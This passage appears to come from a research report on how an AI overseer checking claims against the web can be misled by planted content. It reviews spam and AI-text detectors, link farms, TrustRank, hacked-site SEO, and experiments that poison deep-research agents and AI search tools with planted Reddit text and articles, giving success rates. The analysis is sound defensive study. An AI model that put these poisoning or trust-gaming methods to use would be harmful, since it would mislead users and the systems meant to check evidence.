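The best classifier misjudged 526 pages. It missed 327 spam pages and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 non-spam pages, about 1.3%. Of the 2,236 pages it flagged, 2,037 were spam, a precision of 91%.

That 91% depends on how common spam was in the sample. If a fraction π of pages is spam, and the classifier flags a fraction r of the spam and a fraction f of the honest pages, then

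$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

In the sample, π was 13.8%. Suppose it is only 1%, while r and f stay the same. Out of 10,000 pages, 100 are spam, and the classifier catches 86 of them. It also flags about 133 of the 9,900 non-spam pages, so precision falls to 39%. If one page in 1,000 is spam, precision is about 6%.

An overseer that searches a well-kept library faces this problem, because planted documents should be rare there. A filter that deleted every flagged document would remove more honest evidence than planted evidence, and on a narrow query, losing one honest document could change the verdict. Flags are still useful if someone checks them. In the 1% example, a reviewer who read the 219 flagged pages instead of all 10,000 would find 86 of the 100 spam pages.

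Precision is higher where spammers concentrate. At the spam rate of almost 20% that Gyöngyi and colleagues found in their second-highest PageRank group, the same classifier would have a precision of 94%. These calculations assume that spammers don't respond to the classifier, but spammers adapt to a rule once they know it.

### Why fluent text removes the outliers

Text from a modern language model has normal word lengths, a normal share of common words and word sequences that are neither repetitive nor random. A classifier using the features from Ntoulas and colleagues would therefore mostly label it as non-spam. Stitched pages could already evade some of these features because each sentence was grammatical, but the sentences were copied, so a search for duplicated phrases could find them. That search may miss text from a language model, which can write a new version for every page.

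In the keynote address *About Authenticity in Information Retrieval*, Potthast (2025) observes that the digital information society has relied heavily on writing being difficult. Text that looks as if it took effort may now have taken none. He also reports that many language models used a less varied set of three-character sequences than people did, especially in longer texts, but that OpenAI's o1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini closely matched the human level. Those models date from 2024, and today's are much more capable.

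Generated text is also too common to count as an outlier. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for their detectors' errors. They estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, and that this share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the lowest PageRank, which include many small businesses and personal sites, 11.6% on those with the highest, and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. Most of this text is presumably not spam by any definition. A dog-walking service that uses a chatbot to edit its home page, for example, isn't trying to mislead anyone.

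### Whether retrievers favour generated text

Several research groups have found that embedding retrievers can rank generated passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, a tendency they call source bias. Potthast also says that language models favour generated content in retrieval, but he gives no measurements in his talk. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers put two versions of the same passage into one corpus.

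Xion and Nejdl used two such collections, SciFact for scientific claims and NQ320K for general questions. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, had rewritten every human passage while preserving its meaning. They tested retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. Such training is the standard way to improve a retriever. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the top result was the right passage, in its human or generated version.

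| Retriever | SciFact: human | SciFact: generated | NQ320K: human | NQ320K: generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever, before | 27.7 | 22.7 | 23.5 | 19.6 |
| Contriever, after | 24.0 | 31.0 | 25.9 | 32.5 |
| E5, before | 5.3 | 20.3 | 33.2 | 19.7 |
| E5, after (MS MARCO and other data) | 26.0 | 32.7 | 26.1 | 35.1 |

Before this training, Contriever put the human version first more often in both collections, and E5 did so in one. Afterwards, both put the generated version first more often in both collections. Xion and Nejdl conclude that the bias comes from training and isn't inherent in embedding retrievers. Training on generated passages also produced a strong preference for them. As generated text spreads on the web, it may enter more training sets and make the bias stronger.

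Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. They weighted the top five results, giving higher-ranked ones more weight, then subtracted the generated passages' share of the total weight from the human-written passages' share. A score of −0.2 means generated passages held 60% of the weight and human-written ones 40%.

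Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on relevance labels like those in MS MARCO. They favoured generated text in all 70 combinations of retriever and collection, and 61 of these results were statistically significant. Three of the collections consist of claims to be checked, as an overseer would check them. On these, the five retrievers scored between −0.025 and −0.058 for SciFact, between −0.010 and −0.200 for FEVER, which covers general facts, and between −0.083 and −0.314 for Climate-FEVER, where a negative score means a bias towards generated text. The other eight retrievers gave mixed results, and one of them, BCE, scored +0.642 on Climate-FEVER. The size and direction of the bias therefore depend heavily on which retriever the operator chooses.

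The cause of source bias is less certain. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes it to perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Fluent, conventional writing has low perplexity, and so does most generated text. Huang and colleagues found that the passages people had marked as relevant in MS MARCO also had lower perplexity than the rest, so a retriever could learn to use fluency as a shortcut for relevance. But when they compared perplexity with retrieval scores for about 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, the correlations were tiny, between −0.033 and −0.021. In Xion and Nejdl's test, perplexity agreed with relevance hardly more often than chance. Perplexity is probably one of several surface cues contributing to the bias.

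Huang and colleagues reduced the bias in two ways. The first was to choose training examples so that the relevant and irrelevant passages had similar surface features. The second, which needs no retraining, was to remove from each embedding the component associated with those features.

In these experiments, both versions of a passage had the same meaning, so choosing the generated one did no harm. A false generated passage might have a small advantage over a true human one, but these results don't show how often it would be chosen.

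The language model that reads the results may have a similar bias. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) reports that models choosing between descriptions of products or academic papers mostly picked those written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 over those written by people. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed these experiments and did not detect any extra preference for a model's own writing. If that is right, an operator can't remove the bias just by choosing a judge from a different developer than the one whose model wrote the evidence.

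Evidence from working search systems is harder to interpret. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined sources cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and a detector classed about 16% of them as AI-generated, with 27.8% for Copilot. These sources were spread over 1,754 sites, two-thirds of which supplied only one, so blocking a few bad sites would achieve little. The 16% figure alone is not evidence that the systems favour AI-generated pages, because it is lower than Visokay and colleagues' estimate for the web as a whole. That estimate, however, also counts pages that AI had only edited. In a more direct test, summarised in *User First Intelligence* (2026), Kakimov and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews cited generated documents more often than human-written ones on topics such as health and money, even after controlling for the documents' rank. Generated pages can also crowd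 independent sources out of the results. In an experiment in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), they made up 67% of the available pages but took over 80% of the exposure.

### Why detecting generated text is difficult

Researchers have published hundreds of papers on detecting generated text, and Potthast finds that they give contradictory impressions of how well detectors work. New detectors regularly score very highly on benchmarks, but other studies find that detectors fail outside the conditions of their tests.

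He suggests several reasons. The texts in a benchmark may contain leftover formatting that gives away their origin, and a detector can learn to recognise this instead of the writing style. It can also confuse style with topic. More fundamentally, most benchmarks treat detection as a choice between two groups, people and language models, on the assumption that a sample can represent each. No sample can represent everyone who writes, and a single model can write in many styles depending on its instructions.

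Potthast argues that detection is closer to authorship verification, the task of deciding whether one particular author wrote a text. In 2013, *The Sunday Times* had a linguist compare a crime novel published under the name Robert Galbraith with books by J. K. Rowling, who turned out to have written it. For a web page, the equivalent task is deciding whether one particular language model wrote it. An overseer would need samples of that model's writing, but it usually can't tell which model to suspect.

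Visokay and colleagues found that two open detectors of generated text performed worse on real web pages than on benchmarks. They set the first, from the company Pangram, to give false alarms on 1% of human-written benchmark texts. On pages crawled before 2022, when almost no web text was generated, it flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates were triggering the detector. The second detector, Binoculars, caught 73% of the generated English text in the RAID benchmark, but the researchers estimated with a statistical model that it performed close to chance on actual web pages.

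### Whether better detectors solve the problem

Detectors may improve along with language models, and recent results partly support this. Visokay and colleagues also ran Pangram 4, the company's commercial detector, on 20,100 of the pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. On RAID, it caught 96% of the generated texts that the open detector had caught and 64% of those that the open detector had missed, or about 87% of the generated texts overall.

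The low false-alarm rate largely removes the base-rate problem:

| Detector | Generated text caught (RAID) | False alarms (pre-2022 pages) | Precision if 24% of pages are generated | Precision if 1% are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Pangram, English-only pages | 72% | 4.5% | 83% | 14% |
| Pangram 4 | 87% | 0.01% | over 99.9% | 99% |

Potthast's doubts therefore apply less to the best detector of 2026 than to open ones, at least for false alarms on ordinary web pages. Cost is also a smaller obstacle for an overseer than for a search company. Pangram charges by the word, so Visokay and colleagues could not check all 5.1 million of their pages with Pangram 4. An overseer that reads eight passages per claim might be able to check every passage. But the passages may be too short, because current detectors are unreliable on very short texts and the open Pangram model needs at least 50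 words.

Missed texts are still a problem, because if Pangram 4 misses 13% of generated pages, someone who publishes 20 of them can expect two or three to go undetected. It caught only 71% of the generated text in a benchmark of languages other than English. Both benchmarks consist largely of text from models of about 2023, so the detector may do better or worse on the models a manipulator would use now.

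Manipulators may also disguise their text. Potthast describes a 2019 system that changed about 3% of the words in texts by the same author to make them look like the work of different people. It fooled an automatic authorship verification method, but his group has not yet established how well the approach works with today's technology. Visokay and colleagues' false alarm figures come from ordinary web pages, whose writers had no reason to hide anything.

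A detector's result can be hard to act on even when it seems clear. In October 2026, according to Visokay and colleagues, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI, and the matter was still unresolved when Visokay and colleagues wrote.

Even a perfect detector of generated text would not be enough for an overseer to tell whether a page is planted or false, because people can write false pages by hand and an entirely generated page can be true. An overseer that rejected all generated text would lose about a quarter of the web, including a disproportionate share of the small sites that may be the only sources on a narrow claim. A detector's flag is more informative when combined with signs that don't depend on the writing. One generated page about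 the Norvik 3 proves little, but 50 of them on newly created host names that all lead to the same machine would be suspicious, and the checks from 2004 could still find those.

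## Link farms and the spread of trust from vetted sites

Besides writing text that matches a query, a manipulator can raise a page's importance score by creating other pages that link to it. Under PageRank, the gain is proportional to the number of pages created. TrustRank, a 2004 variant, removes most of this gain by letting importance start only from sites that people have checked.

### How PageRank scores a page

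PageRank gives a page p the score

$$r(p) = a \sum_{q \to p} \frac{r(q)}{\omega(q)} + \frac{1-a}{N}$$

The sum covers every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of links on q, and N is the number of pages on the web. Each page's score is divided equally among the pages it links to, and each share is then multiplied by the decay factor a, usually 0.85. Every page also gets a fixed amount, (1 − a)/N, whatever it contains. Since the scores depend on one another, a search engine starts with rough values and recalculates them until they stop changing much, which took about 20 rounds in the tests by Gyöngyi and colleagues.

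The formula also describes an imaginary person who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time this person spends on it.

Link farms exploit the fixed amount in every page's score. A new page with no incoming links still scores 0.15/N, and its owner can pass most of that to another page by linking to it.

### What a spam farm gains

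Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, calculated how much a manipulator can gain from a spam farm. Suppose n own pages each contain a single link, to a target page, and the target links back to all of them. Links from other people's pages bring the target a further score of L, before the decay factor applies. If b is the score of each own page and t the score of the target, then

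$$b = \frac{a\,t}{n} + \frac{1-a}{N}, \qquad t = aL + a\,n\,b + \frac{1-a}{N}$$

Substituting the first equation into the second and solving for t gives

$$t = \frac{aL}{1-a^2} + \frac{an+1}{(1+a)N}$$

For a farm with 1,000 of its own pages and no links from outside, t is 851/(1.85N), or about 460/N. If every page on the web has at least one outgoing link, the average score is 1/N, so the target scores about 460 times the average.

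Much of this comes from the target's links back to the farm's own pages. Without those links, the target would score about 128/N, because the score that reached it would go no further. With them, the score circulates between the target and those pages, losing 15% at each step. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that no arrangement of the same pages does better. Links among the farm's own pages, or from the farm to other sites, only reduce the target's score. The target doesn't have to link back to every one of these pages, so farms that give it the same score can have different link structures.

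Each extra own page adds the same 0.46/N, no matter how many the farm already has. The cost of pages limits the size of a farm, but according to *Web Spam Taxonomy*, that cost had fallen dramatically by 2005. Farms that would have been too expensive a few years earlier had become very common.

Farms can also cooperate. When the targets of two farms with 1,000 own pages each link only to each other, instead of back to their own pages, both targets' scores rise from 460 to 851 times the average. The two farms' total score stays at 2,002/N, but less of it goes to own pages that nobody is meant to find.

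### How TrustRank spreads trust

TrustRank relies on the observation that honest pages seldom link to spam, because their authors have little reason to. Its inventors, Gyöngyi and colleagues, call this approximate isolation. Spam pages often link to honest ones, however, so a page's links to honest pages are weak evidence that it is honest itself.

TrustRank starts from a few pages known not to be spam, called seeds. Having people check pages is expensive, so they should check the ones that would spread trust to the most other pages. TrustRank finds candidates with inverse PageRank, which runs the PageRank calculation with every link reversed. A page scores highly if it links to many pages that in turn link to many more. People then inspect the top candidates, and the ones they approve become the seeds.

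Trust spreads from the seeds by nearly the same formula as PageRank:

$$t(p) = a \sum_{q \to p} \frac{t(q)}{\omega(q)} + (1-a)\,d(p)$$

The difference is in the last term, where d(p) is 1/s for each of the s seeds and zero for every other page. Dividing by ω(q) splits a page's trust among its links, on the reasoning that people choose links less carefully when they add hundreds. The factor a reduces trust at each step, because confidence should fall with distance from a page someone has checked.

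Gyöngyi and colleagues illustrate this with a web of seven pages:

| Page | Type | Links to | Inverse PageRank | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Honest | 2 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 2 | Honest | 3, 4 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 3 | Honest | 2 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 4 | Honest | 5 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 5 | Spam | 6, 7 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 6 | Spam | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 7 | Spam | None | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Suppose an inspector has time to check three pages. Inverse PageRank selects pages 2, 4 and 5. The inspector approves 2 and 4 and rejects 5, so d is 1/2 for pages 2 and 4. Trust then spreads along the links until the scores stop changing.

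Two of the results are wrong. Page 5 is spam, but page 4's owner was tricked into linking to it. Page 4 links to nothing else, so page 5 receives 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13, which is more than the legitimate page 3 gets. The inspector had rejected page 5, but a rejection only keeps a page out of the seeds and doesn't stop trust from reaching it. Page 1 is legitimate but scores zero because no page links to it.

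### Why farm size stops mattering

TrustRank changes the farm arithmetic completely. If none of the farm's pages is a seed, the fixed amount disappears from both equations:

$$b = \frac{a\,t}{n}, \qquad t = aL + a\,n\,b = aL + a^2 t$$

Solving for t gives

$$t = \frac{aL}{1-a^2} \approx 3.06\,L$$

Here L is the trust that outside links bring in. The number of pages in the farm cancels out, so a farm of a million pages gives its target no more trust than a farm of one page. If L is zero, the target's trust is also zero.

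The farm still multiplies incoming trust, L. The target gets about 3.06L if it links back to the farm's pages, but only 0.85L if it doesn't. If a seed has 20 links and one leads to the target, a target that links back gets 3.06/20, or about 15%, of the seed's own trust. Under TrustRank, a manipulator therefore has reason to stop buying cheap pages and try to get links from trusted sites, for example through comments, hacked sites or expired domains.

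### The AltaVista test

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on the 31 million sites in AltaVista's index. They treated each site as a single page, which made the calculation manageable.

Inverse PageRank alone did not reliably identify honest sites. Many of the highest-scoring sites were spammers' copies of the Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites compiled by volunteers, because a copied directory has very many links. The researchers took the top 25,000 candidates and discarded every site that no major web directory listed, which left about 7,900. They inspected the top 1,250 of these and kept 178 as seeds. Each seed had to be free of spam and belong to an identifiable organisation, such as a university, government body or company, because such organisations' sites were less likely to deteriorate.

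"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" compared TrustRank with PageRank on a sample of 748 sites, using 20 groups for each score, ranked from highest to lowest. Almost none of the sites in the top five TrustRank groups were spam, compared with nearly 20% in PageRank's second group. Spam was most common in PageRank's ninth and tenth groups, where it made up about half of the sites. Spam sites in PageRank's second group fell by an average of seven groups under TrustRank, while most honest sites stayed in about the same group.

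TrustRank did much less well as a filter. A high trust score was good evidence that a site was honest, but many honest sites also scored low, so a low score was poor evidence of spam. If a search engine had kept only the top ten groups, 86% of the sampled sites it kept would have been honest, compared with 82% of the whole sample. It would have discarded roughly 60% of the spam, but also 45% of the honest sites.

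The paper's first author did all the labelling, which took weeks. He had watched experts at search companies work and tried to apply their methods. The researchers acknowledged the risk of bias but could not find such an expert with time to do the labelling. The spammers had built their sites to beat existing rankings, not TrustRank, so the test could not show how well TrustRank would work once they adapted to it.

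### Spam mass

A low trust score can mean that a page is spam or simply that no seed leads to it. Spam mass, which Gyöngyi, Berkhin and colleagues proposed in *Link Spam Detection Based on Mass Estimation* (2006), separates these cases better by comparing two scores. One is the page's ordinary PageRank, r. The other, r′, estimates how much of that PageRank comes from honest pages, using a calculation that starts from a large set of seeds. The relative spam mass is

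$$m = 1 - \frac{r'}{r}$$

Suppose two pages both have 50 times the average PageRank. Honest pages account for 45 of the first page's 50, so its relative mass is 0.1. They account for only 1 of the second page's 50, so its relative mass is 0.98, and something else must explain its popularity. The target of a farm with no outside links has a relative mass of 1.

An obscure honest page with no incoming links also has a relative mass of 1, but its PageRank is below the minimum that the method considers. The method can still mistake a popular honest site for spam if the seeds barely reach its community. Like the target of a spam farm, such a site has a lot of PageRank that doesn't come from the seeds.

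### Bias in the seeds

In 2006, Wu, Goel and Davison, in *Topical TrustRank*, showed that TrustRank favours whichever communities have the most seeds. If t_i is the trust score that a page would get from the m_i seeds on topic i alone, its overall score from all m seeds is

$$t = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{m}\, t_i$$

If 900 seeds are about sport and 100 are about image processing, the sport seeds get 90% of the weight. A spammer who tricks the owners of a few sports sites into linking to a spam page can then make it outrank a legitimate page about image processing. Topical TrustRank calculates a separate score for each topic and adds the scores with equal weight.

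Wu and colleagues tested it on about 350,000 Swiss sites. A Swiss search engine supplied a list of 3,589 known spam sites, and its web directory provided 20,005 seeds in 20 topics. They counted the spam sites in the top ten of 20 groups:

| Method | Spam sites in the top ten groups |
| --- | --- |
| PageRank | 90 |
| TrustRank | 58 |
| Topical TrustRank | 42 |
| Topical TrustRank with further changes | 33 |

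The last result is 43.1% below TrustRank's. The further changes included using finer topics and dropping the less trusted half of the seeds in each topic. To check whether the topics mattered, the researchers split the seeds randomly ten times. These splits left between 46 and 74 spam sites in the top groups, so none did as well as splitting by topic.

Directories are a convenient source of seeds, but 95 of the known spam sites were among the 20,005 seeds. Gyöngyi and colleagues could inspect all of their seeds because they had only 178. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting also helps all sites in small communities, including spam. They measured how far spam fell but not whether honest sites in small communities rose, so the experiment supports their method as a defence against spam but doesn't show that it corrects unfairness.

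### Rating sources for an overseer

TrustRank was designed to find spam, and a site can be free of spam and still be wrong. The maker of the Norvik 3 is an identifiable company and might well qualify as a seed, but its claim about −30 °C could be false. An overseer therefore needs ratings of each source's accuracy.

Such ratings exist, mainly for news sites. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of the social network X, labels posts by the sites they link to, using one list of unreliable sites and another of mainstream outlets. It reports that ratings from the service behind much of this labelling agree closely with those of other experts and of the public. The two lists together provided labels for only about 2.2% of posts, but many of the rest may have had no link, so the lists may cover a much larger share of linked sites.

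Coverage is a serious problem for lists of bad sources. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) combines two such lists into an open dataset of 2,672 sites, while a month's crawl of the web can include more than 40 million. A manipulator whose site gets onto the list can also register another. A list of approved sources avoids this because new sites start with no trust, but that includes honest ones.

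An overseer can use source ratings in the three ways described in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025): removing documents from unreliable sources before ranking, giving credibility some weight in the ranking, and telling the judge about each source's background. Removing documents is the most drastic because the judge never sees what was removed.

The simplest way to weight the ranking is to multiply each document's similarity to the query by a reliability value for its type of source, as *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) does. A planted page with a similarity of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.5 would score 0.45 and rank below an official guideline with a similarity of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.9, which would score 0.54. On 120 health documents, the share of good results in the top five rose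 from 0.48 to 0.72. The test assumed that weak sources could be identified from the documents' metadata, a big advantage that an overseer on the open web usually won't have.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026) ranks documents by combining their source, their agreement with other documents and their relevance score. It gives source the most weight and relevance the least, because attackers try to maximise relevance. But it ranks only the top k documents chosen by an ordinary retriever, so it can't recover a legitimate document that planted ones have already pushed out of that set.

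Reliability scores can also change with experience. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) raises or lowers each source's score according to users' feedback on the answers, so an unknown source could earn trust. But an overseer may have no users to provide feedback, and if it used its own verdicts instead, a source might gain trust by misleading it.

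### Citation graphs without links

Many collections have no links through which trust can spread. In *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) use a language model to infer links between computer security threat reports, which often lack explicit citations. The model compares pairs of similar documents, and if the newer one continues the discussion in the older one, the system treats this as a citation. It then runs PageRank on the resulting graph. For each query, it retrieves twice as many documents as it needs and keeps the half with the highest scores.

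Jia and colleagues planted between one and five false documents for each question in a version of MS MARCO. In most cases, AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10 to 15%. They also tested it on roughly 300 excerpts about hacker groups, with ten planted passages for each of five questions. The system answered four correctly. For the fifth, it retrieved only planted passages and declined to answer because none had much authority.

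Another test resembles a data void. A fabricated blog post said a new internet address was harmless, and no genuine document mentioned the address. The system called the address harmless and cited the post when it ran without AuthRank, but correctly replied that it didn't know when AuthRank was added.

These tests are small, and Jia and colleagues assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the authority score. AuthRank gives every document the same fixed amount of authority, as PageRank does, so an attacker who knew about the score could plant documents that raise each other's scores by appearing to build on one another, much as the pages of a spam farm do. The researchers suggest starting authority from a small set of verified authors instead, which would apply TrustRank's solution to people.

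*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also spreads trust through a graph of relations between documents. Its largest collection held 1,037 documents, while the AltaVista test covered 30,000 times as many sites.

The best recent evidence at web scale comes from *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2025), which reports on models trained to predict whether a site is credible. The models classified about 69% of sites correctly using links alone, 61 to 73% using text alone, and 83 to 85% using both. Links therefore add information that text doesn't contain. But about 650,000 of the labels concern phishing, where a site imitates another to steal passwords, and fewer than 5,000 concern misinformation, so the accuracy figures mostly reflect how well the models recognise phishing.

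In a second test, which is closer to what an overseer needs, Kondrup and colleagues had the models predict expert ratings of news sites on a scale from 0 to 1. The best model was off by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.167 for a program that gave every site the average rating. That is an improvement, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single site.

### The cost to new, minority-language and dissenting sources

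All these methods limit the influence of planted pages by giving little weight to sources that no trusted source has endorsed. Many honest sources also lack such endorsements. In the AltaVista test, 13.2 million sites, or 43%, had no incoming links and got zero trust. Wu and colleagues used 194,000 seeds and found that about 80% of the pages in a crawl of 65 million still could not be reached from them.

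Gyöngyi and colleagues weren't worried about sites that no other site links to, because those sites would appear low in search results anyway. An overseer has more reason to worry, because the only independent test of the Norvik 3 might be on an Estonian heating engineer's new blog.

Several of these systems put new sources at a disadvantage. *CRED-1*'s signals include domain age and popularity, and both presumably count against a new site. Kondrup and colleagues exclude sites with fewer than three links from their graph by default. AuthRank gives a low score to a new report from an unknown author, even if the report is the first to disclose a real threat. Jia and colleagues note that the same property suppresses planted documents, and that they didn't measure how often it suppresses honest ones.

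Reviewers can't approve a site as a seed if they can't read it. Gyöngyi and colleagues couldn't classify 43 sites in their sample, mainly East Asian ones, because no English translation was available. Language models can now read these sites, but they may have little information about who runs them. Without web search, the model that Kondrup and colleagues tested declined to rate 20 to 40% of sites, almost always for lack of information. With web search it declined to rate about 5%, but its ratings then depended on search results, which a manipulator can influence.

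An operator could give each language its own seeds and the same total weight, as Topical TrustRank does for topics. But a manipulator would then gain far more by getting a link from a small language's seed. If one language has five seeds and another has 500, each seed in the first carries 100 times as much weight.

Dissenting sources are at a disadvantage that adding more seeds won't fix. AuthRank is meant to create a citation when a later document continues an earlier one, but usually not when the two conflict, so a correct report that contradicts all the others gains authority only after others start to agree with it. *TriShieldRAG* also rewards agreement with other documents. Rewarding agreement makes a verdict safer when the established sources are right, but it also makes their errors harder to correct in the verdict.

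An overseer can reduce these problems by not treating a lack of trust as evidence against a source. In one version of the trust score that Gyöngyi and colleagues define, a score above the threshold means a page is good, but a score below it doesn't show whether the page is good or bad. An overseer following that rule could treat the Estonian blog as a reason to doubt the manufacturer's claim but not as enough to reject it, and return "not enough information" until somebody checks the blog. But a rival of the manufacturer could then block a true claim with one untrusted page, so the rule works only if people have time to review the disputed cases.

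## Planting material on sites that are already trusted

TrustRank and similar systems don't raise a spam farm's score because of its size, so manipulators have reason to plant links, and sometimes whole pages, on sites that other people have made reputable. If an overseer reads those sites, planted text can mislead it even if the text contains no link.

### From blog comments to rented sections

Blog comments were an early target. In 2003, spammers began to leave comments that contained little more than "cool page" and a link to a commercial site. They usually posted these with programs. Each link passed some of the blog's importance to the spammer's site.

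A listing in a web directory was worth more, because search engines and researchers treated it as a recommendation. Some spam sites got past the directories' editors, as happened in Wu and colleagues' Swiss test.

If a site's owner lets its domain name expire, someone else can buy the name and take over the site's reputation, because old links to the address still work. Suppose an association of heating engineers closes and the maker of the Norvik 3 buys its domain. The maker then inherits the links from universities and trade bodies that once recommended the association.

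When Google banned the abuse of expired domains in March 2024, it also introduced a policy against "site reputation abuse", which means publishing third-party pages on a site to exploit the site's ranking. For example, a newspaper might rent out a section of its site to a marketing company that fills it with coupons. Some hosts were closely involved in producing such pages, and in November Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) tightened the rule. The company explained that content from a third party still counts as third-party content however much the host is involved, as Search Engine Roundtable reported. Plenty of third-party content is still allowed, so someone has to judge each case. Google's staff did this by hand at the time, according to Search Engine Land's *Google site reputation abuse policy now includes first-party involvement or oversight*.

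### An attack through 5,000 hacked sites

Hackers can add their own pages to a trusted site. *deSEO* (John, Yu and colleagues, 2011) analyzes an attack that began in August 2010 and lasted about ten weeks. The attackers broke into more than 5,000 sites, all running the same online-shop software, and added nearly 37 million pages. Each page targeted a popular search phrase, copied text and images from search results for that phrase, and linked to similar pages on the same site and on other hacked sites. Visitors ended up at a fake virus scan designed to frighten them into installing malware.

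Crawlers reached almost half of the hacked sites within four hours and nearly 85% within a day. John and colleagues estimated from incomplete server logs that the attack drew 60,248 visits while they were monitoring it. Including an extrapolation for the 20 days before monitoring began, the total was more than 81,000, or roughly one visit for every 460 pages. Someone trying to mislead an overseer doesn't need this traffic, because one page may be enough if the overseer retrieves it when checking the targeted claim.

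Hacked sites are harder to flag than a spammer's own sites because the domain isn't new and the rest of the site still works normally. John and colleagues' detection system, deSEO, therefore compared each site with its own past. It looked for web addresses that contained search keywords and had a format the site had never used. It then grouped sites whose new addresses looked alike, and sampled 100 pages from each group to see whether they shared a structure. This left fewer than 20 groups for a person to check.

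The researchers turned the confirmed groups into address patterns and tested them on search results from Google and Bing. In 36% of the sampled searches, at least one of the top results matched, and neither Google's Safe Browsing service nor Internet Explorer was blocking those links. Because the patterns match individual addresses, a search engine could use them to remove the planted pages without removing the shop's own.

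### Reddit posts and research agents

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said that companies selling these products had been covertly posting there because AI search engines increasingly take answers from Reddit. Koebler (2026) reported the ban in the 404 Media article *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. The moderators could see the posts but not whether chatbots used them, so their account is better evidence that companies tried to influence chatbots than that they succeeded.

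In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how much such a post might affect deep-research agents, which run many web searches and write a report with citations. They put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription, to three open systems that used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from platforms where users write the content, and more than half of those pages were on Reddit. The agents' searches varied, but the same few pages kept coming up for different questions on a topic.

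The researchers posted nothing online. Their software intercepted the agents' search results, and whenever a chosen page appeared, it added about 13 words to the page's snippet, the short extract shown with a search result. The added words recommended something fictional. For the recommendation to reach the report, the search had to return the page and the agent had to use the added text:

$$P(\text{mention}) = P(\text{returned}) \times P(\text{mention} \mid \text{returned})$$

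| Agent | Runs that returned the planted text | Share of those runs that recommended the fictional item | Share of all runs that did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

In the study's best-known result, 13 words put a recommendation into 38 to 51% of reports, counting only runs that returned the planted text. Over all runs, the figure is 22 to 37%.

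The study's design probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The researchers chose their target pages from the agents' own search records, which an outsider wouldn't have. They also made sure the planted words appeared in the snippet, whereas a search engine might show a different part of the page. They didn't test whether moderators would remove the post first. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models may be harder to persuade.

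A second experiment avoided the snippet problem by adding about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads. The planted text was at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the recommendation still appeared in 30 to 53% of the runs that retrieved the planted text, or 18 to 31% of all runs.

Results varied widely by topic. When the agents retrieved the planted text, they recommended a fictional roadside assistance service in 45 to 100% of reports, but a fictional cryptocurrency in only 0 to 30%. For weight-loss supplements, the agents rarely retrieved the same user-written page twice, and the planted text never reached them. In a later test with 460 more varied questions about supplements, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound 10% of the time.

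Zhang and colleagues compared which sources commercial agents cited, but didn't attack the agents because that would have meant putting false recommendations on the live web. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research, so exposure to planted material may differ widely between products.

### Why some planted topics spread

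Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), at Fudan University in Shanghai, did publish harmless invented material on the live web. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* tested ten AI search tools, four mainly for the English-language web and six mainly for the Chinese-language web. The researchers posted articles on nine sites that the tools often cited. The articles covered three topics: an invented concept, an invented product, and a stance on a question that people already discussed online. Each article contained distinctive details that the researchers could recognise in a tool's answer.

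| Topic | Tools that cited an article within a week | Answers citing one, after the first citation | Answers repeating a planted detail, after the first citation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Existing question | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

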